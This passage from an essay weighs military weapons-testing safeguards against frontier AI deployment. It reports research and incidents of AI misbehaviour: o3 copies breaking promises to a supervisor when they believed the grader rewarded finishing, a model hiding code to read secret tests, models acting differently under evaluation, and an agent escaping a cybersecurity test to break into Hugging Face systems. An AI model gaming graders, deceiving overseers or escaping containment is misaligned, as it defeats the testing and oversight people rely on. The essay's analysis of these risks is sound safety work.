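One such claim about Maven might be that analysts who use it will notice when the record of a building's use is out of date. Testers could plant 300 outdated records in an exercise. If the analysts caught all 300, the 3/*n* rule would support a miss rate below 1 percent. If 2 percent of the records for 13,000 real targets were out of date, or 260 records, the analysts would then probably miss fewer than three, provided that they were as careful in war as in the exercise. The test would measure the software and the people together, which the Army never did for Patriot before 2003.

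The planted records would reveal little about a model that misbehaved on purpose, because it could recognize the exercise and be careful. Apollo's control tests suit that danger better because they don't depend on the model's good behavior in a test, though testers still have to imagine what a hostile model would try. Outdated records are probably the more urgent problem for software that suggests targets to people, but control tests matter more for the agents that Agent Network is developing, which may take many steps between human checks.

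### The strongest case for speed

Delaying the deployment of a frontier model doesn't remove risk, because troops keep using what they had before. That may be an older model, or an analyst with a spreadsheet who can make mistakes when tired.

Suppose testers know that an old model gets 5 percent of its answers wrong. A new model will probably get 2 percent wrong, but there is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden problem and gets 20 percent wrong. Its expected error rate is

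0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Troops should therefore switch to the new model before the tests are finished. If it turns out to be bad, they will probably notice within days and can switch back.

The argument is stronger in wartime. Excalibur's accuracy collapsed within months as Russia improved its jamming, so the results of a year of careful testing can be out of date by the time the testing ends. An enemy that updates its software every week will also gain from every month the Pentagon spends on approval. Better analysis could also spare civilians as well as find targets faster, which is one of the benefits the June memorandum claims for AI.

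The calculation works when errors are frequent and easy to see and correct. GenAI.mil mostly fits that description, because someone who asks for a summary can usually read the original. The calculation works poorly for rare errors that kill people, since users could go months without seeing one and can't undo it afterward. New models also aren't always better. Hateful content, for example, increased from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

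Hegseth's 30-day rule applies equally to a model that summarizes email and one that helps choose targets. The case for speed is strong for email but much weaker for targeting. The Pentagon could follow the rule for most of those three million people and still take longer with Maven.

### Which older safeguards remain

Before the ban, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They gave it prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests, in keeping with the old principle that a manufacturer shouldn't evaluate its own weapons. The number of prompts and the passing score don't appear to be public.

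The Pentagon's leaders have ordered that Maven become a formal program with regular funding, so it may also come under more of the usual rules. The operational test office could then have a larger role, though the 2025 cuts shrank it. The directive on autonomous weapons also remains in effect, but it may not cover software that only suggests targets.

The military says it still requires human approval. The value of that approval depends on how often people reject bad suggestions, but the Pentagon has published no figures on how often Maven's users overrule it.

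AI companies can watch for failures among ordinary customers, but they have largely lost that ability with the military. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitor couldn't block an answer. The Pentagon has good reason to hide its war plans from suppliers, but it then has to look for failures itself. Its record is not encouraging, because it often failed to collect results from equipment it fielded urgently.

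After Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, commanders restricted it within days. The public record shows no similar restriction on Maven after the strike on the school in Minab, though there was reason for one only if Maven had a part in choosing the school. The Pentagon went on to use Maven for thousands more targets, and its use has grown across the military this year.

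## Where the comparison with frontier AI holds and where it fails

A missile classifier and a frontier model are both trained on examples. Nobody can write down exactly what either has learned, and either can be confidently wrong in conditions its developers didn't test. The same arithmetic applies to their rare failures. The comparison fails where a military safeguard depends on something that is true of weapons but not of models. These differences make a model harder to deploy safely than a weapon in some ways and easier in others.

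### A weapon errs without aims

Researchers found that a program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital took the picture. This is ordinary brittleness, because the program would have followed the same bad rule whether or not anyone was checking. A frontier model can also learn rules about whoever is checking it, so it may behave differently when it is being tested.

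In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do the task, or it may learn *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two look identical whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. A program playing a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going in circles, but it had no concept of a reward. A language model that considers cheating on a coding task, and refrains only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. Of the two, only the boat-racing program resembles a brittle weapon.

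Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two explanations by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training. They trained each copy further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one version, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so a copy could not imitate what it had read.

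The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task. The table gives the share of about 300 trials in which each copy broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Even before the extra training, it had broken the promise about 87 percent of the time, but it became more honest when it believed honesty would score well. The copies behaved similarly in a test that tempted them to falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Over the training run, the copies increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's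 leaders, though the increase was clear on some kinds of task and uncertain on others.

These results come from one training run of a model that is now old, mostly on short coding tasks. These copies also lacked the safety training that the released o3 had, and the invented documents may have changed more than the beliefs they targeted. vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. That doesn't refute the original result, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could just mean a poor setup. Olmo 3 probably also had much less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the failed replication means that one can't assume every frontier model seeks reward.

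Other studies and evaluations also show reward hacking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. In June 2026 the evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls such behavior routine in current models but "still somewhat incoherent", which fits a collection of bad habits better than a single stable aim.

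Reward-seeking mainly weakens behavioral tests. If a model is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty, a good score on an honesty test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it expects no grader. This is worse than the usual problem of models recognizing tests, because training against the bad behavior may only teach the model what graders look for. Monitoring is less affected, because a reward-seeker may treat a monitor as another grader and behave well, as long as it believes the monitor is working and can recognize bad behavior.

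### One task against many

Phalanx shoots at objects approaching a ship, so its testers know what to test, but a developer can't list everything people will ask a frontier model to do. Training adds to the difficulty, because improving a model at one task can change how it behaves at others.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how this happens with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let *z* be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as flattery, and let *w* be the factor by which a round of training multiplies that answer's probability. The average amount of the trait then changes by

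Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to score higher, even if the grader never looks for the trait. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and each round of training raises the odds of a flattering answer by 10 percent because those answers happen to be more accurate. After 20 rounds, about 63 percent of answers will flatter the user. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured in real models.

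Training on many tasks may also encourage reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, so they expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on this strategy more. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

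Engineers can usually concentrate new tests on a missile's seeker after improving it, whereas a developer who improves a model's programming ability also has to retest its honesty and medical advice. The range of tasks a model performs also makes operating envelopes, the limits on the conditions in which a system may be used, less effective.

### Identical copies and limits on harm

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) was concerned with how much damage an autonomous weapon could do before a person could intervene. That damage is roughly the number of copies multiplied by the harm each does per minute and the number of minutes until someone stops them. Ammunition limits the damage a weapon can do. Phalanx, for example, can fire for only about 20 seconds before its magazine is empty, whatever its software does.

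A missile battery can fire only the missiles it has loaded, but an AI model has no comparable limit on how many actions it can take. If 10,000 copies of an agent each take one action a minute, they take 600,000 actions in an hour. Most wrong actions do far less harm than a missile, and a company can set spending limits, but someone has to think of each limit beforehand.

Weapons of the same type can share a fault too. Every Patriot with the faulty software had the same clock error, but it was large only in batteries that had been running for a long time. Missiles also age differently in storage. Copies of a model don't wear out, so they behave differently only by chance or because people ask them different things. An attacker who finds a way to manipulate one copy can try it on all the others the same day.

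Using models from several companies restores some variety, but less than a buyer might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, versus the 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when different companies had built them.

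*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports more dramatic figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reason quite differently. Choosing models whose answers look different may not help either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that differences in the meaning of models' answers did not, by themselves, reduce shared failures.

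Using one AI system to check another is less reliable when both can make the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write programs that decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, using a specification from a 1986 experiment with human programmers. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an entrance test of 200 cases, and the researchers ran each of those 48 on a million more. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared mistakes came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

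Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 of the million cases on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on fewer than one. A company that adds a second and third model can therefore expect some improvement, but it can't multiply the models' failure rates together as warhead designers do with switches.

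### Errors that nobody notices

An air defense's failure to stop a missile is usually obvious because the missile explodes, but a reader may never find out that a model left an important fact out of a summary.

Errors in conventional software can also go unnoticed for years. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch operators over missing money, though faults in its Horizon accounting system could make money appear to be missing. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Horizon to show how hard it can be to prove that a computer system has failed. Errors can also go unnoticed when one model is used to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

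The contrast with weapons is easy to exaggerate, because military failures can also be hard to detect. The Army couldn't establish how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, and killing the wrong person may look like success to the people who ordered the strike. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Sullivan thinks errors in civilian uses of AI are often easier to see, because a judge will notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, while secrecy hides military mistakes.

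Whether an error gets noticed therefore depends more on the kind of error than on who makes it. Militaries noticed missed missiles and friendly fire and responded to them, but they often fail to notice mistaken judgments about what someone is doing. Much of the work people give frontier models is analysis and judgment, so the models' errors resemble the kind that militaries have been worst at finding. This weakens any safeguard that relies on correcting failures after they happen.

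### Evidence that expires

The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 and in 2017 was still learning from the system's 2003 failures. Anthropic, by contrast, published safety reports on new models in April, May and June 2026. By the time investigators understand how one model failed, most users may have moved to another.

A modest amount of extra training can change a model's test results. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of a model that differed only in that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. The later version stated about twice as often that it was being tested. A developer who had measured this rate only in the earlier version would have underestimated the later version's rate by about half.

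Evidence about models also accumulates much faster. A popular model can be used more times in a day than a type of missile is in its whole service life, so a developer can quickly estimate how often users encounter an ordinary error. This fast accumulation doesn't help with problems that take time to develop, such as when attackers learn a model's weaknesses or employees gradually stop checking its work. A model may be retired before these problems appear, and its successor may inherit them.

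Frequent replacement therefore undermines both gradual release and reviews that take a year.

### What is easier with a model

Software is easy to test many times. Ron and colleagues ran their interceptor programs 48 million times in all, and no army could fire real interceptors that often. Testers can also run experiments on a model that they couldn't run on a human crew. To test coding habits, Højmark and colleagues made 36 altered copies of o3 at each of four points in its training, 144 in all, gave them conflicting beliefs and compared the results. An army can't make two identical copies of a Patriot operator, convince one that the commander values caution and the other that the commander values speed, and compare their decisions to fire.

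These advantages make common errors easier to find and some hidden dispositions measurable, but they don't make a test realistic. Lack of realism was the main problem with the Sparrow's production tests.

Companies can also keep nearly complete records of what a model does, so investigators of an AI incident can often start with a list of what happened. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. After the Gulf War, by contrast, the Army sent one engineer to inspect craters that people had often already filled in.

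A record of a model's reasoning is less dependable than a record of its actions. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proved that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers puts no limit on how far a model's written reasoning can drift into strange or apparently meaningless language. Koller also proved that a developer can't limit this drift without limiting the expected reward. In experiments, drift appeared when models learned tasks that the original model couldn't already do. Companies may therefore find reasoning hardest to read in their most capable models, the ones whose reasoning they most want to read.

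A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every customer at once, whereas the repaired Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late because it had to be physically delivered. An AI company can also return to the previous version within hours if a new one works badly. Armies can seldom go back after they have retrained their crews and scrapped the old equipment.

The same channel can deliver a bad update to everyone, so it works best when a few customers get each version first. The channel doesn't reach models people have downloaded, or copies on classified networks the supplier can't access. Restoring an old version doesn't recover money the new one has already sent to a criminal.

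Developers can look inside a model, though they understand only part of what they find. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with graders in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its reward fell, which is good evidence that the pattern influenced its behavior. In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues caution that these results show awareness of graders, not reward-seeking itself.

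Inspection has also found a deliberately planted problem. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a model from an earlier exercise at Anthropic. In that exercise, four teams looked for an objective that the model's trainers had taught it to conceal. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. An outside tester with only a customer's access may be in the same position.

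### Who decides and who bears the harm

When an army fields a weapon it has doubts about, a named official accepts the remaining risk on behalf of an elected government. The soldiers who use the weapon can't refuse it, but their commanders need them alive, and so have a strong reason to listen to their complaints. When a company releases a frontier model, its executives decide whether to accept the risk. Customers can choose another product, but a person who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud may never have dealt with the company.

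Sullivan's point that lawsuits restrain companies more than militaries is most convincing for organizations that use AI. Doctors, for example, can be liable for harm from AI that isn't yet part of standard practice, and a patient knows which hospital treated them. But a fraud victim would struggle to learn which company's model wrote the fraudulent message, let alone prove that better safeguards would have stopped it.

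Government involvement doesn't necessarily give the public more information. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Some secrecy is sensible if attackers could exploit the details, but it prevents the people at risk from judging whether someone has accepted too much risk for them.

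Military practices that depend on a chain of command are incomplete when a company adopts them on its own. The company can name an executive to accept the risk, but that executive answers to shareholders.

### Were the military cases chosen because they failed?

People study Patriot, the *Vincennes* and the Sparrow largely because things went wrong. Suppose an armed force fields 100 automated systems in a hurry and five fail badly. A historian who examines only those five will find that all of them were rushed and may conclude that haste caused the failures, even though the other 95 were rushed too.

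This objection is correct about rates and causes. The military cases can't show how often automation fails, or how much safer the weapons would have been with another year of testing. The Pentagon's poor records of its urgent purchases make the problem worse. Secrecy creates the opposite bias because some failures never become public. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

The cases are better evidence of how failures happen. One shootdown is enough to show that an order to ready the launchers can fire a missile if the computer is in automatic mode. We can also learn which safeguards can work from successes such as the F-16's ground-avoidance system and the decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. The need for thousands of error-free trials follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on which cases were chosen.

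Evidence about AI has the same weakness. Højmark and colleagues say they chose the most striking transcripts to print, though they calculated their percentages from all valid trials. News reports of AI incidents rarely include such percentages.

### Would aviation or medicine be a better comparison?

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute aviation's excellent safety record to engineers' near-complete understanding of every critical part. AI companies could achieve this for the software around a model, but not for the model itself. This limits the comparison with aviation, which otherwise looks like a better guide than war because airlines carry members of the public and compete for customers.

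Aviation also shows that competition can weaken a good system. Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to match a new Airbus, and a single faulty sensor could cause the plane's flight software to push the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide, much as the Air Force had restricted Patriot.

Driverless cars are closer to frontier models because they depend on machine learning, and the public may expect much more of them than of human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a Volkswagen chief executive who said that even a tenfold reduction in Germany's roughly 3,200 annual road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused the remaining 320. They report a widely accepted target that driverless cars be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Soldiers under fire will accept equipment far below that standard, so their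 tolerance is a poor guide to what the public should accept.

Medicine is the closest match for testing something nobody fully understands. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Drug regulators rely mainly on trials, which start with a few people and grow to thousands. They also keep watching for side effects after approval, but they can still miss some for years. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, when a trial found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors also prescribe drugs for purposes that regulators never approved, which resembles the open-ended use of a general model.

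But a drug's formula stays the same after the trial, and a drug can't behave differently because it is being tested. Trials often take years, while a model may be obsolete in months. Doctors also decide who gets most dangerous drugs, while anyone can open a chatbot account.

Medicine offers better methods for trials, and aviation offers better methods for engineering and investigation. The military record is more useful where an enemy adapts or where officials deploy a system before the evidence is ready. Companies have been releasing frontier models in roughly those conditions, partly because of competition.

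### Which safeguards carry over

| Safeguard | Differences that weaken it | Differences that help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling tests for common errors | New versions make results expire | Trials are cheap | Carries over |
| Testers independent of the developer | Models change quickly, and outsiders may lack full access | Testers can copy the model exactly | Carries over |
| Outside power to suspend a system | Downloaded copies are out of reach | A company can withdraw a hosted model centrally | Carries over for hosted models |
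| Tests for rare or deliberate misbehavior | The model may behave well only for a grader | Testers can alter its beliefs and inspect its internal activity | Carries over in part |
| Limits on where and when a system may act | A general model has many tasks and no fixed payload | Software can block a forbidden action exactly | Carries over in part, best for agents with one job |
| Simple monitor with a safe backup | Harm often depends on what an action means | The monitor can see every recorded action | Carries over in part |
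| Several independent barriers | Models share errors, and an agent may look for a way around | Engineers can test barriers without understanding the model | Carries over in part |
| Human approval | Agents act too often, and their errors are hard to see | Complete logs allow later checks | Carries over in part |
| Early fielding with later correction | A release can reach millions in a day, and errors may go unnoticed | Companies can restore an earlier version | Carries over in part, for reversible harm |
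| Risk acceptance by a senior official | The public bears harm that a company accepts | None | Carries over in part, mainly for government use |
| Years of service as evidence | Developers replace models within months | Heavy use reveals common errors quickly | Fails |
| One-in-a-million limit on a model's dangerous failures | No theory covers its many tasks or possible aims | Cheap trials help only with failures that testers can recognize and reproduce | Fails |
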